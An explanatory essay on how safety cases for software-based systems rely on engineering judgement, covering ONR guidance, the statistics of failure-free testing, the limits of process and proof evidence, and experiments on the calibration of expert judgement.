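# Engineering judgement in safety cases, and how to state safety arguments so that they can be checked

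## Safety cases, assessors and engineering judgement

A safety case is a documented argument, together with its evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. Regulators of railways, aircraft, nuclear plants and some medical devices often ask for one before they allow a system into service, and some developers of AI models now publish similar arguments. The broader term "assurance case" covers such documents for any property, such as security or reliability.

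Anyone with the time can examine much of a safety case by going through the test records, redoing the calculations and looking at how the developers worked. But an expert often makes the step from that evidence to the verdict "safe enough" in their head, and everyone else has to trust the expert. Engineers call this engineering judgement, or expert judgement.

For nearly all of its life, software that shuts down an industrial plant only monitors the sensors. When a reading crosses an alarm threshold, the software has to run a long shutdown sequence correctly. Each such occasion is a demand, and the chance that the software fails on a demand is its probability of failure on demand. *Formalising a Software Safety Case via Belief Networks* (Delic, Mazzanti and Strigini, 1995) works through a fictional system of this sort. (A belief network is a diagram of linked uncertain quantities that a computer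 can calculate with.) The paper assumes 500 demands over the system's lifetime. If the probability of failure on demand is 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one failed shutdown is about 40%. At 1 in 10,000, it is about 5%.

### Who writes the case and who decides

In Britain's nuclear industry, the organisation responsible for a site (the dutyholder) writes and owns the safety case. The assessor, the independent person or body who decides whether the case is good enough, is the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). ONR's *Safety cases*, the current guide for its inspectors, states that a project should have an adequate case before it moves to its next stage, for instance from design to construction. Early on, the case is mostly a statement of intentions and principles. By the time the plant operates, it should contain finished arguments and the evidence for them.

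ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced the guide as a single replacement for two older ones. A taskforce commissioned by the Prime Minister had called for simpler safety cases with less duplication. ONR wants safety cases to go back to being practical documents that dutyholders use to run their plants, rather than paperwork for the regulator.

Strigini (2004), in *Formalism and judgement in assurance cases*, describes a regulator who must reduce an often unmanageable amount of evidence to a yes-or-no decision on whether the system is safe enough to operate.

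ONR expects a reader to be able to trace a safety case from its claims, through its arguments, to its evidence. A claim is a statement that the reader is meant to accept. For the shutdown software, the main claim might be "the software fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands". The evidence is the facts offered in support of the claim, such as records of 50,000 simulated demands without a failure, or the number of faults the developers found while debugging. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. It has to include, for example, the reasons for expecting software that behaves well on a test rig to do so in a real emergency. ONR leaves the layout and notation to the dutyholder.

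Safety cases for computer-based systems depend heavily on that reasoning. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) starts from the premise that these systems are usually too complex for traditional methods of reliability assessment. Without a robust justification for a lower figure, a dutyholder may generally claim no better than about 3 failures in 10 demands, which is hardly any protection. With current techniques, the lowest figure ONR considers justifiable for a single system is 1 failure in 10,000 demands. The safety case therefore has to justify any figure below the general limit, which can mean one up to 3,000 times lower.

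ONR asks for this justification in two argument legs, which are separate lines of argument for the same claim. The dutyholder must show excellence in how the developers produced the software, and must also have an independent team examine the finished product. Testing the product is not enough by itself because, as a report on safety-critical software published by ONR explains, the quality of the methods for specifying, designing and coding also affects the result. The assessor therefore has very different kinds of evidence about a single number.

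### Confidence, and probability as a degree of belief

Confidence is the probability that a claim is true, as judged by the person who makes or assesses it, and doubt is one minus confidence. Both describe the claim, whereas the probability of failure on demand describes the software. An assessor might be 95% confident that the software fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, which leaves 5% doubt.

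Delic and colleagues use the Bayesian reading, in which a probability is the degree of belief that a person can rationally hold in a claim. A claim that is already either true or false can therefore have a probability. To be rational, a person's beliefs must be consistent with one another, and new evidence must change them by the right amount. The probability before the evidence is called the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior.

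The same report gives an example in which 3% of software modules contain a certain bug. An inspection raises an alarm on 87% of the modules that have the bug and on 1% of those that don't. Out of 10,000 modules, 300 have the bug, and the inspection catches 261 of them. It also raises a false alarm on 97 of the 9,700 clean ones. Since 261 of the 358 alarms are real, an alarm should raise the belief that a module has the bug from 3% to about 73%. Delic and colleagues remark that people commonly expect an alarm to be wrong only 13% of the time, when it is wrong 27% of the time. These people confuse the share of buggy modules that the inspection misses with the share of alarms that are false.

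The word "confidence" can cause the same confusion. If the shutdown software failed on 1 in 1,000 demands, it would have about an 8% chance of passing 2,500 test demands without a failure. A statistician may therefore report a clean run as 92% confidence that the software is better than that. But the 8% is the chance of a clean run if the software were that bad, not the chance that the software is that bad given a clean run, which also depends on the prior. In its guide to computer-based systems, ONR asks for failure probabilities at a "confidence level" of 95 to 99%. This is the statistician's phrase, so readers have to check which meaning is intended.

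Delic and colleagues count having to choose a prior as a strength, because the evaluator must either base it on sound evidence or show that any plausible prior would lead to the same conclusion. Some critics dislike having to choose one because it looks like letting opinion into the calculation.

### The two roles of engineering judgement

According to Strigini, people rely on engineering judgement when they trust whoever is making a claim enough to accept it without a detailed argument. This happens in two situations.

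Sometimes the expert's opinion takes the place of missing data. For example, the safety case for the shutdown software may need the chance that a sensor freezes at its last normal reading. Nobody has measured it, so an experienced engineer estimates it at 1 in 10,000.

At other times the expert supplies the verdict. The assessor may have test results, an audit of the development process, a proof that certain errors can't occur and a list of past faults, but no established science for deciding how much weight to give each. The expert considers this evidence and concludes that the software is good enough. That opinion takes the place of a theory, or of an argument too complex for anyone to have written out. It is probably harder to correct than an opinion about a sensor, which someone can check by measuring the sensor.

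Either way, the experts may not know which rules they applied. Strigini points out that if they could write the rules down in full, the safety case would rest on those rules, which other experts could examine and dispute, and nobody would need to appeal to judgement.

Even a good safety case contains some judgement. Somebody has to see that a simple piece of arithmetic is right, because if every such step needed its own argument, the case would never end. For Strigini, rigour largely consists of arguing openly for the parts where people are likely to go wrong, and leaving only the easy parts to judgement. People will disagree about some of the steps in between. But in Strigini's experience, when engineers explicitly invoke expert judgement about a system's dependability, they often do so to support a claim about something hard.

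Strigini notes that some experts' judgements are routinely quite good, but objects that readers of a safety case usually have no grounds for telling which experts these are. A reader could reasonably trust an expert who had enough relevant experience for the claim in question and a record of accurate judgements in similar circumstances. Safety cases don't commonly include that information, and Strigini doubts that many important ones could. The problem is worse when failures are rare, because someone who judges systems that should fail only once in 10,000 demands will see very few failures to learn from.

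ONR's 2026 guide for inspectors lists, among the symptoms of a deficient safety case, expert judgement that underpins claims "without sufficient rigour and challenge". The guide is meant to inform the inspectors' own "regulatory judgment", so assessors use judgement too.

### Unfinished arguments and made-up numbers

Delic and colleagues described the underlying problem in 1995. One modest piece of evidence in a safety case might be that the developers of the shutdown software used a good programming language. A good language makes mistakes rarer on most projects, provided that the programmers are competent and the schedule is reasonable. The evidence for this may itself be a count of errors on earlier projects, which is stronger if there were many projects and they closely resemble this one. A full safety case has dozens of such items, and they affect one another.

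They wrote that people so often fall back on engineering judgement "as a label for incompletely developed arguments" because arguments like this are complicated and hard to verify. On this view, the expert may have sound reasons but has not written them down, and calling them engineering judgement makes the omission look like a method.

They also quoted the physicist Richard Feynman's blunter view that engineering judgement "means they are just going to make up numbers". Feynman had served on the presidential commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. NASA officials had said that their uncrewed and crewed programmes differed in philosophy, one using numerical probability and the other engineering judgement. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman asked why, in that case, the judgements were so far apart. An independent engineer put the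 chance of the main engines causing a mission failure at 1 or 2 in 100. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300, engineers at the manufacturer 1 in 10,000, and NASA management 1 in 100,000.

In Physics Today (1988), Feynman described asking three engineers and a manager to each write down the chance of engine failure. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200. The manager wrote that the figure could not be quantified, and that studies, checks and experience determined reliability. When Feynman pressed for a number, the manager gave a reliability of 100%, then conceded a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure.

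Four slips of paper from one meeting can't show how common this is, or who was right. The two groups of engineers in the earlier list differed from each other by a factor of about 30, so the disagreement wasn't simply between engineers and managers. The manager's written answer was a list of evidence, and the number that followed had no visible connection to it. With no written reasoning between the evidence and the number, nobody in the room could tell where the manager and the engineers had begun to disagree.

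As a remedy, Delic and colleagues proposed stating the arguments precisely enough for other people to verify and criticise them. They used belief networks, while other researchers draw diagrams of claims and evidence. They acknowledged that precision can't make up for missing knowledge, and that no mathematics will show that a barely tested product of an untried method is very dependable. They also expected the work to be painstaking, and promised only that it would make assessments more trustworthy.

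### Checking an argument and contesting it

Verifying an argument means checking whether its conclusions follow from its premises. Criticising it is a separate job, which involves asking whether the premises are true and what the argument leaves out.

The Challenger inquiry examined a safety argument whose arithmetic was correct but whose assumption was unsound. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded one ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of a full radius, so officials concluded that they had a safety factor of three. Feynman objected to their assumption that shallower erosion was safe. The rings were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong. And since nobody understood why the erosion varied from flight to flight, nobody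 could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one.

The argument for the shutdown software can be challenged in the same way. Delic and colleagues' calculation treats each demand as independent of the last, because restarting the plant practically wipes the system's memory of earlier events. Someone who knows the plant might notice a problem with this assumption, such as a log file that survives every restart and is slowly filling the disk. The arithmetic would still be correct, but it would no longer support the claim.

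Delic and colleagues wanted software to check that the calculations were consistent, so that assessors could spend their time on the premises. They also thought an expert's judgement was worth contesting where a full proof was out of reach, as it would be for many claims that failures are very rare. They suggested starting from the expert's verdict and working backwards to build a hypothetical argument that leads to it, inventing probabilities where there are no data. The expert then says whether the invented figures are believable. If no believable set of figures leads to the verdict, the verdict may be wrong. If a believable set does lead to it but depends on a figure that nobody has measured, people know what to measure.

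## What testing and process evidence can show

The most direct way to support a claim like "the shutdown software fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands" is to run the software many times and count the failures. A short calculation gives the number of runs needed. A test team could finish the runs for some claims in months, but testing a single copy of critical aircraft software for long enough to support the failure rate expected of it would take hundreds of thousands of years.

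### The failure-free testing rule

If software has a probability p of failure on demand, it passes N independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^N. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, the testers need enough tests that software as bad as p would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. When p is small, (1 − p)^N is almost exactly e^(−pN), which falls to 5% when pN is about 3. So the testers need about 3/p tests without a failure, or about 4.6/p for 99% confidence.

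For the shutdown software, demonstrating a bound of 1 in 1,000 requires 3,000 tests without a failure. A bound of 1 in 10,000, the lowest figure that ONR considers justifiable for a single system, requires 30,000. If each simulated emergency lasts ten minutes, one test rig can run 30,000 in about seven months. The software-based primary protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station had to meet a bound of 1 in 1,000, which statistical testing could feasibly demonstrate (Martyn Thomas, *Safety-Critical Systems*, 2017).

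Software that flies an aircraft works continuously, so engineers state its failure rate per hour and count hours instead of tests. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four "safety integrity levels". The lowest level allows up to 1 dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives 300,000 failure-free hours as the time needed to show, with 95% confidence, that software meets this limit. That is 34 years of continuous running. The usual limit for catastrophic failures in civil aviation is 1 in a billion hours, which would take about 340,000 years to show with the same confidence.

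Thomas repeats one sensible derivation of the aviation figure. In it, 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in all. Each aircraft has 10 systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in 10 ways. If each of those 100 failures happens once in a billion hours, the whole fleet will have about one catastrophic failure in its lifetime, on average.

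### Running many copies at once

Only the total number of hours enters the calculation, so testers can save time by running copies in parallel.

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free hours (95% confidence) | One copy | 100 copies | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months | 30 hours |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years | 34 years |

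Cost is one obstacle to demonstrating very high reliability by testing. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, remark that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than 10 copies. If a system failed once in a billion ten-hour flights, the target they considered, testers with even 10,000 copies would wait 114 years on average to see the first failure.

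The 30 hours in the table raise another problem. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object that running a million copies for an hour each gives no confidence that the software will run for two hours. Those runs would miss a fault that builds up slowly, like the log file filling the shutdown computer's disk.

Driverless cars largely avoid the cost problem, because every car in a fleet runs the same software and does useful work while it adds to the record. The same rule applies to miles. A fleet that drives 30 million miles without a serious-injury crash supports a claim of fewer than 1 such crash in 10 million miles. If there has been one crash, the fleet needs about 47 million miles to support the same claim. A claim of fewer than 1 death in 100 million miles requires 300 million miles without a death. A fleet's record can therefore support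 claims about common events, such as minor collisions, long before it can support claims about deaths.

### When the count is valid

Thomas lists three conditions that must hold under the rule for those miles to count. The software must meet the same mix of inputs in future as it met during the test, every dangerous failure must have been detected, and the software must not have changed since. A driverless car company that updates its software or moves to a snowier city has to show why the old miles still count. Thomas adds that most arguments for reusing old software in a new safety-critical system fail all three conditions.

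Ladkin and Littlewood, who defend statistical evaluation, are just as strict. They describe a developer who assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS signals in any way. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Running the software with a good signal, for any number of hours, would not have revealed the dependence.

Daniels and Tudor go further and reject the usual statistical models for most software. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020. The testing rule would then give 95% confidence in a failure rate below about 1 in 12,000 hours, and the program would fail the next day.

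Thomas replies to a version of this objection that a given bug always causes a failure in the same circumstances, but those circumstances arise unpredictably, so it makes sense to speak of a probability. That seems right, but it only justifies using probability. The rule also requires the probability to stay constant from one test to the next, and in the leap-year example it doesn't. If Daniels and Tudor are right about how common such faults are, test records support even weaker claims than the rule suggests.

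Faster computers make it easier to run more tests, but they do less to support these assumptions. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisit their earlier work and point out that testers can now simulate very long periods of operation cheaply. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment can be trusted, including the program that checks whether each output is correct.

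### What a clean record says about the future

A regulator may be less interested in a bound on the failure rate than in how long the software will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated this for software that has already run for a time T without failing. They assumed a constant but unknown failure rate, and an observer who begins by treating every possible rate as equally plausible. The clean run makes high rates less believable. Averaging over the rates that remain, the chance that the software survives a further time t is

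T / (T + t)

This probability is one half when t equals T. A program that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of getting through the next year and a 10% chance of getting through the next nine years. An observer must already have seen a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of seeing a billion more.

This prior gives the same bounds on the failure rate as the testing rule, so the statistician's confidence and the observer's degree of belief happen to agree. But Littlewood and Strigini concede that it is unrealistic, since an observer usually knows something about how the developers worked. They looked for priors that would let an observer conclude, after only 1,000 hours without failure, that the software had an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. In one of their examples, the observer had to believe before the test that the chance was already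 46%, so the test added only 4 percentage points.

### Fixing faults and writing the software several times

Developers normally repair the faults that testing reveals, so the software improves during testing. Statisticians can fit a trend model to this improvement and estimate the current failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini did this for a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures are found early, and the remaining faults cause failures only rarely. In data they cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, a possibility that most of these models leave out.

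Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They repeated the calculation for five other programs. Finding the last necessary bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program, even if the trend held far beyond the data.

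Software that acts rarely can be tested in less time. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a day and testers could try an input every tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target would fall to 1.3 years. This is why the shutdown software is easier to test than flight controls, which take ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli warn that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, so few would see such a large reduction in test time.

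Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, programmers wrote 27 versions of a program, the experimenters ran them all on a million inputs, and versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the teams never communicate, because some inputs are hard for everyone. A failure in one version therefore makes a failure in another more likely.

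A year of testing may not reveal that versions tend to fail together. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. The test would most likely show no joint failures, and someone who then assumed the versions fail independently would estimate a system failure rate more than 300 times lower than the real one.

### Proof, track records and standards

If testing can add so little, most of the confidence has to come from evidence about the design and the developers. Engineers in other fields have good evidence of this kind. For example, they can load a beam well beyond its working load and infer that it will hold lighter loads. Engineers can't make that inference about software, because it can process a large volume of data correctly and still fail on one unusual value.

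Littlewood and Strigini give two reasons why a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification may not show that the program is reliable. The proof may contain a mistake, in which case it provides no information about the failure rate. The proof also concerns a formal description of the program and its surroundings, so even a correct proof won't reveal that the specification leaves out something about the real plant. In 2011 they observed that methods of proof had improved, but that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

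A developer's track record has the same weakness as a test record, and it contains far fewer trials. Suppose that a development method has succeeded on all of its last n projects, that the next project is comparable, and that the observer began with no opinion about the method. Littlewood and Strigini give the chance of another success as (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes, there is still a 10% chance that the new product misses its target. Even this estimate is probably optimistic, because nobody has a measure of how similar two software projects are, and there is seldom much evidence that the earlier products met such strict targets.

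Standards such as IEC 61508 prescribe development practices, which are more demanding at higher safety integrity levels. Thomas said in a 2017 lecture that the correlation between most development methods and failure rates in service is weak at best. DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, states that developing software to a given level does not establish a failure rate for it.

*Issues in Safety Assurance* (Thomas, 2003) reports a 2001 analysis of aircraft code by German and Mooney. They used tools that examine code without running it, and found no significant difference in defects between software at the highest level and software one level below. The programming language seemed to matter more. Code in C had a defect every 6 to 60 lines, and code in SPARK, a language designed for this kind of analysis, had one every 250. The comparison of levels is evidence against assuming a tenfold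 difference in failure rate between each level and the next. It doesn't show that the stricter practices are useless, because it covers only two neighbouring levels and only about 1% of the defects had safety implications.

Testing, proof, track records and compliance together justify more confidence than any one alone, but no one knows how much more. The testing rule can't be used to work this out, because it ignores everything except the test record. *Rigorously assessing software reliability and safety* (Strigini and Fenton, 1996) points out that the rule gives the same bound for a program by the best developers on the market as for one by unskilled amateurs, if both have the same test record. Prior beliefs can represent the difference between the developers, but someone has to justify the numbers used for them.

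In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that the people who rely on IEC 61508 still disagreed about what compliance with it shows. Strigini adds that an organisation that has paid for a lot of evidence naturally wants some credit for it, which puts pressure on whoever writes the argument to claim more than the evidence supports.

### Thomas's remedy

Thomas (2004) writes in *Engineering Judgement* that testing cannot practically show that a system meets even the lowest safety integrity level of IEC 61508. A manufacturer with hundreds of identical copies in service could show this, but many safety systems have only a few copies. Developers have also proved few systems correct, so the safety authority uses its judgement to accept the figure in the safety case. Thomas asks whether the profession needs different international standards and regulation, and whether countries should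 cooperate on components and tools to replace the "proprietary, unsound and over-complex products" then available.

In the 2003 slides, Thomas proposes abolishing the integrity levels and requiring a formal specification for every safety system. By default, only independently reviewed proof or statistically valid testing would count as evidence in a safety case. Anyone relying on weaker evidence would have to say so, get the agreement of the main parties affected, and settle in advance who is liable for an accident. If early use contradicted an assumption in the case, the operator would withdraw the system for reassessment.

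These rules would show where the case relies on weaker evidence and give someone a financial reason to be careful about it. The case would still require judgement, because even a sound proof does not establish that the specification fits the real world.

Thomas also wants regulators to relax the target failure rates. Systems seem to miss the present targets without causing many accidents, and impossible targets lead engineers to focus on satisfying the standard instead of on safety. But a looser target for the software is safe only if the rest of the system can tolerate the extra failures. Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing for this from the start, with separate safety mechanisms so that safety doesn't depend on a single program being nearly perfect. Where that isn't possible, they wrote in 2011, society could accept a less demanding requirement early in a system's life, and should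 treat the choice as a political decision about acceptable risk.

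## Experiments on the accuracy of expert judgement

Assessors rely on judgement where testing and proof are not enough, but when failures are rare, an expert's past predictions are weak evidence of how good their judgement is. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, imagines an expert who has judged twenty products over a career to be very unlikely to cause an accident, none of which has caused one so far. If the expert had put each product's chance of an accident at under 1 in 10,000 but the real chance were 1 in 100, there would still be an 82% probability that none of the twenty had caused an accident.

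Strigini therefore turned to psychology to see how experts reach their conclusions and whether their methods suit the task. Strigini warns that the review relies on researchers who are sceptical of human judgement.

### Recognising patterns and estimating probabilities

Experts know many rules for solving problems in their field and are good at seeing which rule fits. An engineer may spot a flaw in a design because it resembles flaws in earlier designs. Strigini expects experts to be fairly reliable at this, although they may miss a kind of flaw they have never seen. When no familiar rule fits and they have to reason the problem out, they seem to make the same kinds of mistakes as everyone else.

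To estimate the chance of a rare failure by intuition, an expert would have to keep an unconscious tally of past events and combine the counts by something like the rules of probability. People mostly take shortcuts instead. They judge an event likely if examples come easily to mind (availability), and they start from an initial figure and adjust it too little (anchoring).

According to Strigini, a person can become an expert in intuitive judgements of reliability only if they have seen a large and fair sample of similar cases, learned how those cases turned out, and had evidence relevant to the judgement.

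An expert who says "this product fails less than once in 10^9 hours" would need to have seen several products that convincingly achieved that rate. The testing rule requires as many failure-free hours for just one product as 300 fleets like the one in Thomas's derivation would fly in their lifetimes, so the expert can't have seen the cases or learned their outcomes. The expert's evidence is also doubtful if Thomas is right that development methods reveal little.

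An expert who predicts one failure a year may well have seen many systems that fail about that often, but a test can confirm such a rate directly, so the assessor needs the expert's intuition less. Strigini also points out that an expert who says a system will miss a very strict target is easier to believe than one who says it will meet it, because the pessimist has probably seen projects fail that way.

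### Branches missing from a fault tree

Many safety cases contain a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into the events that could cause it. Somebody has to judge that no important cause is missing. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people read a tree for a car that fails to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) also describes the experiment.

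One group of 93 college students saw a fault tree for a car that fails to start. It had six named causes (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh branch for "all other problems". Two smaller groups saw trees with three of the named causes removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch, after being warned that the named causes probably didn't cover everything. If the smaller groups had allowed fully for the missing causes, they would have added the share the first group gave those causes to "all other problems". They added only a small part of it there and spread the rest over the causes they could still see. The researchers then repeated the study with professional car mechanics.

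| Who saw the short tree | Causes removed | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" with the short tree | "Other" if people had allowed for the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | starting, ignition, mischief | 8% | 14% | 47% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, engine | 8% | 23% | 61% |
| 16 mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 6% | 22% | 44% |

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as lay people, which seems a little harsh, because they moved about 40% of the missing share into "other", compared with 16% for students with the same short tree. Experience may have helped, though the comparison rests on 16 mechanics with the short tree and 13 with the full one. The mechanics still overlooked more than half of what was missing.

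In a second study, people who saw a short tree also thought starting failures less likely overall. *Fault Trees* reports that people gave a branch more weight when it appeared as two branches. An assessor usually reads a tree drawn by the developer, and these results suggest that how it is drawn will affect the assessor's estimates. Strigini recommends listing the relevant events as a separate task, before anyone assigns them probabilities. An assessor could make that list before opening the developer's tree.

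### Overconfidence

A well-calibrated person is right about 90% of the time when they say they are 90% sure. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which 66 people chose the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. Up to odds of 3 to 1, the odds roughly matched the results. At 100 to 1, about 1 answer in 100 should have been wrong, but 27 in 100 were. At a million to one or more, 10 in 100 were wrong. Almost a third of the participants gave odds above 50 to 1 that homicide was more common than suicide, which was false. Slovic and colleagues suggest that they made this error because homicides are easier to recall.

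Another 40 people first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and calibration. They did somewhat better, but when they gave odds of 50 to 1 or more, they were right only 83% of the time. Those odds imply being right at least 98% of the time.

Engineers often express uncertainty as a range. In experiments with many kinds of people, participants set bounds that they were 98% sure contained the true value, but the value fell outside those bounds 20 to 50% of the time.

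Hynes and Vanmarcke (1976) tested the judgement of geotechnical engineers, and Christian (2007) gives the figures in *The reliability of the geotechnical enterprise*. In 1974 a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology piled fill onto an embankment north of Boston until it failed. Seven acknowledged experts predicted how much extra fill this would take, and each gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer. The embankment failed after 18.7 feet of fill was added. The experts' best estimates averaged 15.6 feet, which Christian considers good, since the total height of the embankment matters more than the last increment. But none of the seven ranges contained the true value, and it fell between the stated minimum and maximum of only three experts.

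If each range had had a 50% chance of containing the answer, independently of the others, the chance of seven misses would have been 1 in 128. The ranges weren't independent, because all seven experts were predicting the same event, and one unusual feature of the clay could have misled them all. The audience's results weaken that explanation. Twenty-six members of the audience made the same prediction with much less time to work on it, and 16 of their ranges contained the answer. Christian says it isn't clear why the audience did better.

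The Reactor Safety Study, a large American nuclear risk assessment from 1975, used a procedure that had produced strong overconfidence in experiments to set its ranges for the chance of a core melt. An official review in 1978 concluded that the ranges were certainly too narrow, but could not determine by how much.

### Base rates and counts

In Delic and colleagues' software inspection example, people overrate an alarm because they forget how few modules have the bug, a frequency that psychologists call the base rate. Professionals neglect base rates too. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 review of about 20 comparisons between human forecasts and simple statistical formulas. Most of the forecasters were clinical psychologists. Although the formulas used only part of the information that the clinicians had, they were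 more accurate in almost every case. Meehl attributed this partly to the clinicians' neglect of base rates.

The wording of a question affects how accurately people answer it. Many people who get a problem wrong when it is stated in probabilities get it right when it is stated in counts, such as "300 of 10,000 modules have the bug". The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that people are therefore fairly good natural statisticians, and that many of the famous errors come from forcing them to think about the probability of a single event. Strigini accepts the practical advice to use counts, but not the full defence of people's judgement. An assessor who thinks in counts still has to get them from somewhere, and vivid cases come to mind first. Changing the wording also does not always help. Asking for odds instead of probabilities reduced some biases in one experiment and had the opposite effect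 in another.

Strigini also describes a procedure by Kahneman and Tversky for bringing the base rate back into an estimate. For the shutdown software, the expert would first choose a group of comparable systems and find out how widely their failure rates vary, then make an intuitive estimate for this system. The interviewer would then ask how often the expert, given two such systems, could tell which one fails less often. If the expert could do so only about half the time, their impression of this system carries no information, and the estimate should return to the group's average. The better the expert can tell systems apart, the further the estimate may stay from that average.

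### Where intuition earns trust

Professional weather forecasters are the usual example of well-calibrated experts, and specialists in horse-race betting are well calibrated too. Forecasters make predictions often and soon learn the result, and their employers score them and base pay and promotion partly on the scores. Experience without this feedback doesn't seem to prevent overconfidence. Strigini mentions bankers, clinical psychologists and civil engineers among the professionals who were overconfident despite knowing their field.

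Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree when they began their joint paper but mostly agreed, although Kahneman had spent his career demonstrating flaws in intuition and Klein had studied the successes of people such as fire commanders. They concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer valid cues, and enough practice to learn them. In one of their examples, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't explain how at first, but interviewers drew out a set of cues, some of them missing from the medical literature. By contrast, experts in a long study of political forecasting did no better than untrained newspaper readers, probably because nobody can foresee such events far ahead. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s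 that expertise develops only under conditions that can be specified.

A person can be expert at one part of a job and not at another. Auditors may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. So an assessor's skill in finding design errors is weak evidence that they can estimate failure probabilities well.

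People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Strigini describes experienced flight instructors who came to believe that praise made students fly worse. An unusually good flight is partly luck, so the next one is usually worse whatever the instructor says. Kahneman and Klein tell of a physician in the early twentieth century who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing between patients, and so was spreading the disease.

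Confidence in a judgement is a poor guide to its accuracy. According to Kahneman and Klein, people feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is weak and repetitive. In a safety case, ten reports from one developer may agree because they share an assumption, and an assessor who reads all ten will probably feel more confident than the evidence warrants.

### From the laboratory to the assessor

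Most participants in these experiments were students or other lay people. They answered unfamiliar questions in a short session, and critics argue that some of them misunderstood what the experimenters wanted. An assessor may have months, many documents and colleagues who raise objections. However, Kahneman and Klein note that researchers have found large anchoring effects in courtrooms and property deals, so some of the errors also occur outside the laboratory.

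None of the experiments above tested assessors deciding on a whole safety case. The closest subjects were the engineers at the embankment and a group of software engineers whom Strigini mentions. The software engineers believed that they found more bugs by testing a program than by inspecting it, but the experimenters' log showed that they found more by inspection.

Strigini uses these results in a limited way. They refute the general claim that people's intuitive statistics can be trusted, so anyone who relies on an expert's judgement has to give reasons for trusting that expert on that question. They also show which ways of asking a question tend to produce errors, but they can't be used to estimate how wrong a given assessor is likely to be. This seems right, because calibration varies so much between professions that an average over all of them would mean little.

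### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Even if safety engineers can't get daily feedback as the forecasters do, an analyst can test them before using their opinions, as in Roger Cooke's Classical Model. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) explains how the method works.

The analyst mixes the questions of interest with calibration questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the calibration questions or will learn them later, but the experts don't know them. For the shutdown software, a calibration question might be how many faults the operators of a similar system reported in its first year. Each expert answers every question with a range or a set of probabilities.

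The analyst then gives each expert two scores. The statistical accuracy score measures how plausible the expert's results would be if the stated probabilities were correct. Suppose an expert gives ten 90% ranges and seven of them miss the true value. If each range really had a 90% chance of containing the true value, seven or more would miss in only about one set of ten in 110,000, so the score is close to zero. The information score rewards narrow ranges, because good calibration alone does not make an expert's judgements useful. As Strigini remarks, a forecaster could become perfectly calibrated by announcing the yearly average chance of rain every morning, but those forecasts would not help anyone tell which days were more likely to be wet.

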